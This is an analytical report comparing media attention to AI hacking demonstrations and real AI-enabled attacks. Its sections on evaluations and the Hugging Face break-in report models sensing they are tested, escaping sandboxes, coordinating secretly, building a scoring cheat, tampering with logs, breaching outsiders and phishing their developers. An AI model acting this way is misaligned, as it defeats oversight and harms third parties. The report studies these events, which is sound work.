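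Models may also behave differently when they can tell that they are being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, warns that this has become more common, as has exploiting loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss dangerous abilities before a model's release. In about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found internal signs that the model was considering whether it was being tested. Those tests examined the model's conduct rather than its hacking skill, so they don't show that it held back in the hacking trials.

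Which errors matter more depends on the target. For exposed servers and neglected websites, the lack of defenders in the tests makes little difference, because many real targets have hardly any defences either, and the attacks of 2026 confirmed that AI agents can break into them. For well-defended organisations, April's tests could easily have overstated the danger. Zero Energy makes that less likely, but no simulation reproduces a security team whose members know their own network.

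### Does a capable model mean a serious risk?

Even a perfectly realistic test would measure only part of the risk, as Lukošiūtė and Swanda, then both at Cisco, argued in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (February 2025). A test of a model's abilities identifies a possible harm and partly indicates how often it might happen, but not how bad it would be. How often attackers use an ability also depends on whether it saves them money, lets them reach more victims, requires little expertise and helps them avoid detection.

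Lukošiūtė and Swanda use phishing as an example. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, even though language models write fluent emails cheaply and OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022. They suggest that writing emails was never what held phishers back, but accept that attackers may have been slow to adopt the technology.

For their own case, they then wrote 100 technical questions that an attacker might put to a chatbot, phrased so as not to sound malicious. One was how to search part of a Linux system for access keys. They put the questions to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model complied with at least 90% of the questions and answered between 33% and 55% correctly.

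Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk to be moderate, though those scores might look alarming. A chatbot sped up attackers' work a little but did not let them reach far more victims, and attackers still needed expertise to use its answers.

The paper discusses the objection that nobody can reliably predict which abilities attackers will adopt, so testing abilities broadly provides an early warning. Lukošiūtė and Swanda reply that researchers cannot study everything and need some way to choose. A weakness of their method is that the "moderate" rating came from reasoning about attackers' incentives, not from data on what attackers did.

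The rating applied to chatbots that are long obsolete, but the reasoning has held up better. The paper said that the later stages of a ransomware attack might be relatively easy to automate, and warned that openly available tools for this would raise the risk considerably. JadePuffer automated those stages about 18 months later. In *A Mythos moment?*, written for the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz takes a similar approach to the risk to whole systems, arguing that its medium-term size depends on who has access to the best tools, on computing power and on economic incentives.

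### Building tests from real attacks

One way to make tests more relevant is to base them on what attackers do. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) draws on more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, recorded by Google's threat intelligence team. It also draws on consultation with experts and public records of major attacks, whether or not they involved AI.

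From this material they derived a set of representative attack chains, each running from first research on a target to the final theft or damage. They chose types of attack that were common and severe and that seemed likely to benefit from AI. The abstract counts seven chains, but the paper lists six:

- phishing
- malware
- denial of service, which overwhelms a website or network
- intercepting communications
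- SQL injection, which slips commands into a website's database
- attacks through previously unknown flaws

For each chain, the researchers looked for bottlenecks, the stages that require the most time, effort or expertise from human attackers. If AI makes such a stage much easier, attacks that once weren't worth the effort may become worthwhile. The researchers worked with outside organisations to write 50 new challenges aimed at the bottlenecks. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 12, including six of the eight easy ones and four of the 28 medium ones, but none of the 12 hard ones. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model could not carry out a complete attack or give much help with a high-impact one. That model is several generations old, so the result is now mostly of historical interest.

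The more lasting finding is that other evaluators had concentrated on AI's ability to find and exploit flaws, and had given less attention to how it might help an attacker avoid detection or keep access to a system after breaking in. Tests without defenders can hardly measure either kind of help.

The study leaves a gap between tests and attacks. Its 12,000 records are of attempts, so they show what attackers wanted from AI but not what worked. The study also relied partly on earlier test results to decide which attacks AI was likely to help with. But the records contain information that testers could not have produced on their own. For example, few of the accounts that Anthropic banned had used Claude to move between computers inside a network, which is a central part of most cyber ranges. Those few accounts were riskier than average, so the ranges may be testing something rare but important.

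### What tests and incidents can prove

A successful test proves that a model can do something under the conditions of that test, but a failure does not set an upper limit on what is possible. The first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial network, because it got stuck in the ordinary computer systems that came before the industrial equipment. The failure was therefore almost no evidence about whether it could attack the equipment itself, and the version that Anthropic's partners already had later solved the whole range.

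An incident with good evidence of the AI's role proves that somebody used AI against a real target. It also shows that an attacker thought the attempt worth making, which no test can show. It is weaker evidence of how capable the AI is, because investigators often see the break-in that worked but not the failed attempts before it.

Neither laboratory demonstrations nor records of real incidents alone show how often attacks happen or succeed. A model that completed The Last Ones in six of ten runs would not necessarily break into 60% of companies, because real companies' networks differ from that test network. The 289 attacks in Miessler's dataset don't give a rate either, because nobody knows how many attempts went unreported or how many organisations attackers could have reached.

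The campaign against online stores comes closest to showing how often attacks outside the laboratory succeed, because the researcher who watched it could count both the sites the agents tried and the sites they breached. But its success rate of one in twelve covers only one hacker and one selection of websites over a few weeks. A general estimate would require the same two counts from many campaigns, including those that breached no sites.

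## Do demonstrations in fact receive more attention?

No published study has measured whether AI hacking demonstrations receive more attention than AI-enabled attacks. Partial counts give conflicting results. In August 2025, general news outlets readily covered a real extortion campaign that became public in the same week as a ransomware prototype. In April 2026, one AI model's test results alarmed central banks and governments, while Mexican authorities were still disputing that a large AI-enabled breach had happened.

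### What researchers have counted

The closest research on news coverage deals only with real attacks. *Understanding patterns of cyber conflict coverage in media*, by Maschmeyer and Smeets, describes a study that took hacking operations from security firms' reports and counted the news stories about each. Coverage varies enormously. In 2014 the Russian security company Kaspersky exposed The Mask, a highly advanced spying group, but this made few headlines. Olympic Destroyer, which disrupted computer systems at the 2018 Olympics, drew more than 2,000 stories.

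The European Repository of Cyber Incidents' *EU Media Reporting Tracker Oct 2023* (2023) compared each type of attack's share of EU media coverage with its share of the repository's own database. The media under-reported data theft compared with attacks that overload or deface websites, which are easier to see but often do less damage. The same method would suit demonstrations, but it would require a complete list of them, which nobody keeps.

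Research on AI risks in general doesn't show whether demonstrations receive more attention than real incidents. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared the risks that journalists write about with those in academic papers. Malicious use of AI was the second most common category in the news and the third most common in the papers, 71% of which mentioned it. Journalists evidently don't neglect misuse, but the category can include both real fraud and fraud that somebody thinks possible, and the ranking doesn't separate the two.

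### What a fair comparison would need

To compare the two fairly, a researcher would list all the demonstrations and attacks disclosed in one period before looking at how much coverage any of them got. The researcher would then count articles about each one in the same outlets over the same number of days.

Those days should run from the disclosure, not the event, because EuRepoC found that European media reported incidents an average of six months after they began. The events also need to come from the same period, since the amount of AI news changes over time. The OECD notes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

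Some articles would be hard to count. One news agency story can appear in dozens of newspapers, and one article can cover both a demonstration and an attack. The researcher would also need a rule for events that first looked like attacks but turned out to be tests, because readers of the early stories thought a criminal was responsible.

Finally, the researcher should report the median as well as the average, because the average would not show whether the typical demonstration and the typical attack each got no articles.

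Nobody appears to have published figures for web searches, page views or hearings on either of the two pairs of events that come closest to matching. The available evidence is dates, article lists and the articles themselves, so the two comparisons illustrate the problem but don't establish whether demonstrations receive more attention.

### PromptLock and a real extortion campaign

On 26 August 2025 the security firm ESET announced that it had found the "first known AI-powered ransomware", which it called PromptLock. The program sent fixed instructions to an OpenAI language model that anyone could download. The model returned small scripts, which the program ran to list a victim's files, inspect them, copy data out and encrypt it.

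Infosecurity Magazine reported that ESET had not seen PromptLock in any real attack and thought it might be a proof of concept or unfinished work. The function for destroying files did not appear to work yet. The Bitcoin address for the ransom traced back to Satoshi Nakamoto, the currency's pseudonymous creator, and an attacker seeking payment would be unlikely to use it.

PromptLock was in fact the New York University prototype that the OECD's monitor lists as a hazard. Md Raz, a doctoral candidate, and colleagues had built it to show that language models could carry out a complete ransomware attack. They uploaded it to VirusTotal while testing it, and ESET found it there. According to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, ESET learned of its origin two days after announcing it. Infosecurity Magazine added a correction to its article on 5 September.

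On 27 August, the day after ESET's announcement, Anthropic published a report on criminals' use of Claude. In the most serious case, a hacker used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. The Japan Times (2025) reported ransom demands of $75,000 to $500,000. Claude Code helped the hacker scout networks, break in and choose what to steal. It also analysed the stolen data to work out how much to demand, according to SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real*.

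These two events are unusually well suited to comparison. They became public a day apart, both involved extortion, and both were presented as new. ESET called PromptLock a first, and Anthropic called the hacker's reliance on AI "unprecedented".

Infosecurity Magazine covered PromptLock and Anthropic's report in a single article, so the outlet and date are the same for both. The article discussed PromptLock first and spent about twice as many words on it as on Anthropic's whole report. It spent two sentences on the extortion campaign described in that report.

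General news outlets, however, reported the extortion quickly. The Japan Times ran a Bloomberg story about it on 28 August, and Malaysia's The Star published the same text that day as *Anthropic says attacker used AI tool in widespread hacks* (2025). Semafor followed a day later with *Hackers use Anthropic’s AI in large-scale cybercrime attempt* (2025). The technology site Engadget also covered it in *Anthropic admits its AI is being used to conduct cybercrime*.

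The OECD's entry on the prototype has only five articles, all from 4 to 6 September. Three are from the technology and security outlets PCMag, The Register and CyberScoop. The entry therefore misses the first stories about ESET's discovery and undercounts PromptLock's coverage.

The early stories about PromptLock also complicate the comparison. On 26 August they described malware that somebody, possibly a criminal, seemed to be developing, and only the September stories were clearly about a university experiment. Counting both as attention to a demonstration would include interest that arose partly because people mistook the experiment for a real threat.

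Coverage of the prototype could also draw attention to the real case. SecurityWeek wrote its article because New York University had come forward, but used much of it to tell readers that criminals were already doing what the prototype was built to show. Counting articles on the assumption that demonstrations and attacks compete for attention would overlook this effect.

The evidence from that week doesn't show that the demonstration received more attention than the extortion. One security magazine gave the demonstration more space, but at least four general or technology outlets covered the extortion within a few days or so. A full count might find more coverage of either one.

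### Claude Mythos and the Mexican breach

The imbalance looks much larger in April 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and its unusual hacking results. Three days later, Gambit Security published its full technical report on the theft of Mexican government records.

Between 7 April and 8 May, the OECD's monitor created at least ten entries about Mythos. One of them, OECD's *Anthropic Restricts Release of Claude Mythos AI Over Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), lists 21 articles from the four days up to 10 April, all in Arabic, Hindi or Korean. English-language coverage must have gone into other entries, such as OECD's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Raises Global Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), which has the same date, so the 21 articles are a small part of the total.

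There is no matching count for Gambit's technical report, so nobody can calculate a ratio. The report was also a follow-up to a story Bloomberg had broken in February, when the monitor recorded the breach as an incident in the OECD's database. By April, the new information was a longer list of stolen records and a better account of how the attacker had worked. It would be fairer to compare the first week of Mythos coverage with the first week of coverage of the Mexican breach.

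The number of entries is a poor measure of attention in any case. The monitor's software groups articles into entries, and it split coverage of one announcement across several. It can also combine separate events in one entry. OECD's *AI Models Enable Unprecedented Cyberattacks, Raising Global Security Concerns* (2026) lists Mythos among the models that attackers had used to hack hundreds of devices and steal government data. The entry is dated 3 April, four days before Anthropic announced the model, and in the monitor's other early entries Mythos had harmed nobody. Someone counting entries could count this one as a demonstration or as an attack.

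Even so, the official reaction to Mythos was large. One of the 21 articles reported that the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve had met bank heads to discuss the risk. By mid-April the European Central Bank was warning banks about the model, according to OECD's *ECB Warns Banks of Cybersecurity Risks from Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026). OECD's *Japan Responds to AI Cybersecurity Threats from Anthropic's Mythos Model* (2026) reports that Japan's government ordered a review of its cybersecurity strategy and negotiated for access to the model. Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute, by contrast, denied that anyone had breached them.

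It is less clear that these officials were reacting to a demonstration as such, because Mythos was also a product that some companies could already use and others wanted. The White House opposed giving more organisations access, according to OECD's *White House Opposes Anthropic's Expansion of Mythos AI Access* (2026). One Indian broadcaster's story was about a fall of up to 3% in shares of the software companies Infosys and TCS. Investors and regulators would have had much less to react to if this had been a laboratory result from a model that nobody planned to release.

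Part of the attention also went to a real intrusion. Unauthorised users got into the restricted Mythos preview later in April, and the OECD monitor's *Unauthorized Access and Global Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Claude Mythos AI Model* (2026) combines that event with the general alarm.

At least two of the 21 articles about Mythos also mentioned earlier criminal use of AI, and one of these described harm to government bodies. The monitor's software classified that article as reporting an incident, although its main subject was Anthropic's defensive project.

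In the same database, one entry on PromptLock has five articles, while Mythos has at least ten entries, one of which has 21 articles. The two best-known demonstrations differ so much in coverage that neither can represent demonstrations in general.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was an evaluation incident, so it belongs on neither side of the comparison.

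OpenAI was testing some of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, on ExploitGym, the set of known software flaws that models try to exploit. The models had no direct internet connection and could install software packages only through an internal server that stored copies from public sources.

*AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack* (Moyo, 2026) uses the two companies' statements to describe what happened next. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the package server's software and used it to gain more control over OpenAI's research systems, moving from one machine to another until they reached one with internet access. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold ExploitGym's solutions.

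At Hugging Face, they used a malicious dataset to exploit two flaws in the dataset-processing system and run their own code on one of the company's machines. They then took fuller control of that machine, collected passwords and keys, and spread through several groups of internal servers over a weekend. Hugging Face found that they had accessed a limited number of internal datasets and several credentials. It saw no sign that they had altered the public models and datasets that its users download.

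METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, later investigated with help from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a coordinated hack that lasted several days. Each agent was supposed to work alone in its own sandbox, but between 7 and 13 July about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

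Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours, the agents had developed a cheat that worked on any ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it, and tried to tamper with logs along the way. At least one agent recognised that another was doing something malicious and refused to take part.

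OpenAI said in its first statement on the break-in that the models were looking for secret information that would help them cheat, such as the solutions. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, because they already had a way to cheat and needed it to get past the scorer.

The investigation had limits. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that a small team spent six days at OpenAI, and that OpenAI had decided which dates counted as part of the incident. Deutscher's *Researchers link more cyberattacks to OpenAI agent swarm* (2026) reports that in late September researchers connected further attacks to the agents.

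### Other tests that reached outsiders

The Hugging Face case led Anthropic to check its own records. At the end of July, the company disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations during hacking tests (OECD, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests*, 2026). The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests, had mistakenly left the machines connected.

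*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) describes basic methods, such as guessing weak passwords and using services that required no password. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it.

OpenAI and Meta then acknowledged incidents in Irregular's tests too. OpenAI's model had compromised a website because the site had the same name as the fictional target. Irregular attributed all of these incidents to the same fault in the test environment and stressed that no model had broken out of a sandbox. In the Hugging Face case, by contrast, the models had to find their own way out.

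The UK's AI Security Institute reported another kind of case in early August. It had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test. The model invented online identities, slipped harmful code into software that outsiders were working on, and tried to deceive its developers with phishing emails.

OECD's *AI Models Exploit Security Vulnerabilities During Testing, Raising Safety Concerns* (2026) combines these cases in one monitor entry and credits the British institute with revealing all of them. According to Martin, the institute reported only its own test, and the companies disclosed the rest. A reader who relied on the entry would undercount the incidents.

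In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in from an Irregular test. It happened in January, but nobody noticed it until August, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Discloses Fourth AI Hacking Incident Involving Claude Opus 4.6* (2026). An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outsiders' systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic then extended its search to about 481 million transcripts of its models' work and found nothing else as serious.

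The January case got no attention for seven months, even from the company whose model caused it, which is good evidence that coming from a laboratory does not guarantee an event attention. Once OpenAI's incident was famous, Anthropic looked for similar cases and the press had a reason to report them. Much of the attention that summer may have come from a single event, so the later stories should not be counted as independent examples of the media's interest in tests.

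The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies. Few of them probably received nearly as much coverage as the Hugging Face break-in.

### Harm, autonomy, a famous developer or a test?

The amount of damage doesn't explain why the Hugging Face incident became famous. The company lost control of a few internal datasets and credentials, whereas the extortion campaign of August 2025 exposed medical and financial records at 17 organisations. The possibility of worse damage may have drawn more attention than the damage itself. Richard Ford, a technology chief at the security company Integrity360, told Moyo the incident was the moment that many in his field "have been warning about".

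Autonomy is a more plausible explanation, partly because it also explains why some attacks that had nothing to do with a test became famous. Anthropic's November 2025 report on Chinese espionage described a real operation in which Claude did most of the tactical work. Coverage reached well beyond the security press on the first day. OECD's *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025) lists an article from the American political site The Daily Caller. JadePuffer, an extortion operation run by an agent, became news for much the same reason.

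The same feature appears in headlines about the attacks of autumn 2026. IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026), about the agents that broke into more than 100 company websites, put the $50 cost in its headline. The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026) gave the hacker's AI agents as much prominence as the stolen records.

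But these cases are all well known, and finding autonomy in each of them proves little unless obscure cases mostly lack it. *AI Hacking Incidents* records how much of each attack the AI ran and how many publishers reported it. A researcher could therefore quickly test the autonomy explanation for real attacks, though not for demonstrations, by checking whether the 92 attacks that AI partly or fully ran tended to be reported by more publishers than the other 197.

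A famous developer helps a case get attention. PromptLock, the 2025 extortion, the espionage campaign, the Mexican breach and the Hugging Face case all involved Claude or an OpenAI model. These include both real attacks and tests, so the effect could apply to either.

It can't explain every difference, however. The AI Incident Database, which relies on people to submit news reports, has 16 reports on one of the Irregular cases, in which Claude Opus 4.7 got into a real company's live systems (AI Incident Database's *AI agent system developers*). It has only three on an earlier Anthropic test, although Anthropic developed both models. In that test, testers told a version of Mythos Preview to get around its sandbox's network restrictions and contact a researcher. The model did so, and also posted details of its method on public websites (AI Incident Database's *Incident 1613*).

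The difference between 16 and three might be because the Opus case harmed an outsider. Timing may also have contributed, since the Opus case came out two weeks after Hugging Face's announcement, while the Mythos case competed for attention with other news about Mythos that week.

Researchers could use the Hugging Face disclosures to test the remaining explanation, that people paid attention because the break-in came from a laboratory. The public knew about the intrusion for five days before OpenAI announced on 21 July that it came from a test. Researchers could compare the daily number of articles and searches before and after that announcement.

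A jump in coverage on 21 July would show that the new information mattered, but not which part of it, because the public learned of the famous developer and the test at the same moment. Any first explanation of a mysterious attack would probably have brought some extra coverage too. The Irregular cases have the same problem, since in each one a major AI company's model escaped from a test. The available cases therefore can't separate interest in laboratory tests from interest in OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

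### How many publishers report an ordinary attack

Most attacks receive much less coverage than the well-known cases. Only 20% of the attacks in *AI Hacking Incidents* were reported by two or more independent publishers, and about 70% were reported by just one.

For most attacks, then, the main evidence that the attack happened is one organisation's account, often from a security firm describing what it found on a customer's network or an AI company describing its own users. The dataset draws on 240 sources for its 289 attacks, so some sources must cover more than one attack.

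These counts measure how well sourced the attacks are, which is only loosely related to how much coverage they get. If a hundred newspapers repeat one company's report, readers will hear a great deal about the attack, but there is still only one independent account of it. For example, almost everything written about Anthropic's espionage case was based on Anthropic's own account. Conversely, two security firms might publish independent technical notes on an attack that hardly anyone reads.

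The number also depends on how hard the people compiling the dataset look for articles. Once they have enough evidence to grade an attack, they have little reason to look for more.

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found the same weakness in the AI Incident Database. It analysed 962 incidents with 4,743 reports. Each incident had between one and 58 reports, with an average of about five. The database's founders had expected the number of reports to indicate how much interest an incident had attracted, but one prolific contributor often submits many of an incident's reports. One such contributor told the researchers that they stopped searching when new articles no longer added anything interesting, or when they ran out of time.

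Richards and colleagues therefore decided not to use the number of reports as a key factor in their analysis. Their reasoning also applies to the two Claude tests, which had 16 and three reports, so those counts are only weak evidence of how much attention the tests received.

Even within one database, an entry can cover one incident or several. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1201* covers the extortion of 17 organisations, North Korean operatives' fraudulent job applications and a criminal's sale of AI-written ransomware, because Anthropic had described them in one report. The same database gives the two Claude tests an entry each, so comparing the number of entries would make real crime look rarer than it was.

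The publisher counts also lack a comparison group, because the dataset includes no demonstrations. The share of demonstrations with a single publisher could be 70% too, or it could be 99%. Most research papers start with one publisher, the team that did the work.

### Why a list of famous cases misleads

Most people who believe that demonstrations dominate the discussion are probably thinking of a few famous examples, such as PromptLock and Mythos. Even if every example is correct, the selection can be misleading because it leaves out the events that people have forgotten.

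For example, suppose that researchers carried out 1,000 demonstrations in a year and 10 became famous, and that there were 177 attacks and nine became famous. *AI Hacking Incidents* lists 177 attacks for 2026 up to mid-November, but the other numbers are made up.

| Invented example | Events | Famous | Chance of fame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 1,000 | 10 | 1.0% |
| Attacks, counting only those reported | 177 | 9 | 5.1% |
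| Attacks, if the true number were ten times higher | 1,770 | 9 | 0.5% |

A reported attack was about five times as likely to become famous as a demonstration. Demonstrations still account for 10 of the 19 famous cases, and reported attacks for nine, because there were many more demonstrations. The famous cases alone therefore don't show that the public prefers demonstrations.

The claim that demonstrations receive more attention can be true by one of these measures and false by the other. The 10 to nine lead describes what people are likely to have heard about, which matters if famous events shape their view of the danger. The chance that an event becomes famous describes how the media and the public treat it once it has happened.

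The answer depends on how many attacks go unreported, which nobody knows. If 90% never reach the public record, as the table's last row assumes, there were really 1,770 attacks, and each was half as likely as a demonstration to become famous. The chances would be equal at 900 attacks, and the real number could be higher or lower than that.

The number of demonstrations is just as uncertain. If there had been only 100, with the same 10 becoming famous, each would have had a 10% chance of fame, about twice that of a reported attack. The total depends on what counts as a single demonstration. ExploitGym could count as one or as 898, one for each flaw in it. Likewise, the campaign against online stores could count as one attack or more than 100.

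A researcher could avoid some of this by counting each public disclosure once, whether it is a paper, a company's announcement or a report from a security firm. ESET's discovery and Anthropic's report of August 2025 would then count as one each, and so would every obscure paper and security notice from the same week. The comparison would leave out attacks that nobody made public.

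## What does research on salience and news predict?

Older research suggests which kinds of event should get more attention, although existing counts cannot show whether demonstrations get more than attacks. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied why some dangers come to mind more easily than others, and media researchers have compared newspaper coverage with actual events. Almost none of this work concerns AI-enabled attacks, so any predictions about them are inferences. The main findings also lead to conflicting predictions.

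### Judging frequency by what comes to mind

People often judge how common or likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. Tversky and Kahneman named this the availability heuristic in *Availability* (1973). It usually works, because common things are easier to remember than rare ones, but it fails when examples are memorable for some other reason.

In one of their ten studies, Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place. But words that start with a given letter are easier to think of, and 105 of the 152 people chose first place for most of the letters.

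In another study, people listened to a list of 39 names, 19 of very famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. People asked to recall the names remembered an average of 12.3 of the very famous ones and 8.4 of the others. In a separate group, 80 of 99 people wrongly said that the list had more names of the sex with the very famous people.

Something similar could happen with AI and hacking. AI ran the whole attack in only 25 of the 289 cases in Miessler's dataset. Someone who mainly remembers JadePuffer and the break-in at Hugging Face would probably guess a much larger share, and underestimate how often AI merely assists a person.

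The availability heuristic does not in itself favour demonstrations over attacks. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that seeing a real overturned car by the road makes an accident seem more likely for a while, and that a vivid fictional film about an accidental nuclear war does the same for nuclear war. They offered both as familiar experiences and did not test either.

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people judge familiar and unfamiliar events differently. For a familiar kind of event, people recall past cases. For an event that seems unique, they try to construct a story that leads to it, and if they can't think of a plausible one, they treat the event as very unlikely. A real attack adds to the cases people can recall, while a demonstration gives them a story they might not have constructed themselves. Demonstrations should therefore most influence beliefs about attacks that have not happened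 yet.

That influence does not necessarily distort judgment. Tversky and Kahneman quote a 1962 study of flood plains, in which managers seemed to worry only about losses as large as those from recent floods, or smaller. A company that thinks only about past attacks could make the same mistake, and a good demonstration might correct it.

The availability heuristic explains what people conclude from the events they have noticed, but not why they noticed them. Attention may also make a risk seem more severe, not only more common. Mrkva, Cole and Van Boven (2020), in *Attention Increases Environmental Risk Perception*, argue that merely attending to an environmental risk has this effect because it makes the risk more frightening and more distinctive. If the same holds for hacking, the events the press chooses to cover will seem more serious partly because of the coverage.

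### Dread and unfamiliarity

People judge a danger by more than how likely it seems. Slovic (1987), in *Perception of Risk*, summarised studies in which people rated hazards on qualities such as how new and how controllable they were. Across 81 hazards, two dimensions accounted for much of the variation. "Dread" combined lack of control, catastrophic potential and fatal consequences. "Unknown risk" combined being new, hard to observe and slow to cause visible harm.

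The more dread a hazard evoked, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked nuclear power the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies. Experts, whose judgements followed yearly deaths more closely, ranked it twentieth.

An AI agent that could shut down a water supply would score high on both of Slovic's dimensions, dread and unknown risk. AI-assisted fraud is a familiar crime committed with a new tool, and its victims usually lose money rather than their lives. Slovic's findings therefore suggest that people will react strongly to demonstrations of extreme abilities and to real attacks on essential services, but weakly to most AI-assisted fraud.

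Slovic also argued that an accident can matter as a signal of worse to come. A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider disturbance, because people understand trains. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody at the time but had enormous consequences for the nuclear industry, because people took it as a warning. A laboratory demonstration could have a similar effect, since it can warn of danger without hurting anyone.

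The comparison has a weakness, because Three Mile Island was an accident at a working plant. Lack of control is part of dread, and a test that goes as planned suggests that someone is in control. By this reasoning, a test that escapes the laboratory should alarm people far more than one that stays there. That fits the reaction to the Hugging Face break-in, but it explains less well the alarm over Claude Mythos Preview in early April, before any unauthorised access.

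### What newspapers report about death

Combs and Slovic (1979), in *Newspaper Coverage of Causes of Death*, compared the deaths that two American newspapers reported with official statistics. According to a passage quoted in *Charting Death*, the newspapers ran about three times as many articles about homicide as about all diseases combined, and the homicide articles tended to be more than twice as long as those about deaths from disease and accidents. The passage as quoted gives almost 1,000 deaths from disease for every death from homicide, but the death rates in a companion study imply a ratio of about 92.

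That companion study, *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* by Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), examined 184 days of one local newspaper for 41 causes of death. Nineteen of the causes never appeared, including diabetes and breast cancer. Homicide killed 23% fewer people than suicide, but the newspaper reported it 9.6 times as often.

Recent studies have found the same pattern in much larger collections of news. Gardiner and Allan, in *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death*, describe Calvin Isch's analysis of 823,406 articles from major American outlets between 1999 and 2020. The outlets published one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease and 36 articles for every death from terrorism, so terrorism received more than 11,000 times as much coverage per death as heart disease.

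Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) examined coverage of 15 causes of death in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News during 2023. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of the deaths but received 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism received more than half. The study counted only articles that mentioned a cause several times, to exclude passing mentions. Coverage differed little between the three outlets despite their different politics.

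These results support the prediction that a dramatic attack will receive far more coverage per victim than a routine one. They don't support the broader idea that demonstrations draw attention away from real harm, because homicide and terrorism have real victims and none of these studies includes anything like a laboratory demonstration.

Our World in Data gives two explanations for the imbalance. Heart disease kills nearly 2,000 Americans every day, so the headline would be the same every day, whereas each terrorist attack is a new event. Rare events also have identifiable victims whose stories journalists can tell. A murder usually has both novelty and an identifiable victim, so data on deaths can't easily separate the two explanations.

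In AI and hacking, novelty and identifiable victims often don't occur together. A demonstration may be new but has no victim, while a pensioner who loses her savings to a voice-cloning scam is an identifiable victim, but hers may be the hundredth such case. Real attacks should get more coverage if identifiable victims matter more, and demonstrations have an advantage if novelty does.

The type of danger may also influence which remedies readers favour. Isch found that articles on chronic diseases mostly recommended changes in individual behaviour, while those on sensational risks concentrated on government policy. Coverage of AI could divide in the same way, though nobody appears to have checked. Stories about fraud might include advice to hang up on suspicious callers, while stories about powerful models might include demands for regulation.

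### Distorted coverage and accurate beliefs

Distorted news may give people distorted beliefs. Lichtenstein and colleagues found large errors in people's estimates of how often different causes of death occur, and suggested that the news was partly responsible. Only 20% of the students in their study knew that strokes killed more Americans than accidents, although strokes killed 85% more. Telling people about these biases and asking them to avoid them did not improve their estimates.

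But the link to the news has not held up well. In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) reanalysed the American data along with later studies from Germany and Switzerland. The media over-reported dramatic causes of death in all three countries, but people overestimated how often these occurred only in the original American data. Together, the three datasets gave moderate evidence that people's estimates were no more biased towards dramatic causes than towards undramatic ones.

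The number of cases people could recall among their own friends, relatives and acquaintances was a better predictor of their estimates. Pachur concluded that people may discount examples from the media when they doubt that these are useful for the question.

This finding matters for the more common AI-enabled crimes. Many people probably know somebody who has received a fraudulent call or message, so they could have a reasonable idea of how common fraud is even if newspapers seldom mention it, though they may not know whether the criminal used AI. Hardly anyone knows a victim of an espionage campaign run by AI agents, so people have to rely mostly on the news to judge how common such attacks are.

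Pachur's results cover only estimates of yearly deaths. He accepts that the media may still affect how much people worry and what they want the government to do first. Our World in Data cites a survey in which 33% of Americans who often get local crime news were extremely concerned about crime affecting them or their families, compared with 10% of those who rarely get it. This is only a correlation, and worried people may seek out more crime news.

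### Which stories journalists choose

Harcup and O'Neill (2001), in *What Is News?*, studied a month of leading stories in three British national newspapers and identified ten "news values", qualities that make an event more likely to become news. These included surprise, bad news, the number of people affected, the involvement of powerful individuals or organisations, and follow-up, meaning a connection with a subject already in the news. Their 2017 update extended the list to 15, adding values such as conflict, drama, exclusivity and strong pictures or video.

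Real attacks offer more bad news, conflict and drama, because they have a victim and usually a criminal. Demonstrations are more likely to surprise, since researchers usually publish them because they show something new. A demonstration that tests a model from Anthropic or OpenAI involves a powerful organisation, but so does an attack that uses one of their models. Laboratories can also supply charts and recordings, while the theft of a database leaves little to photograph.

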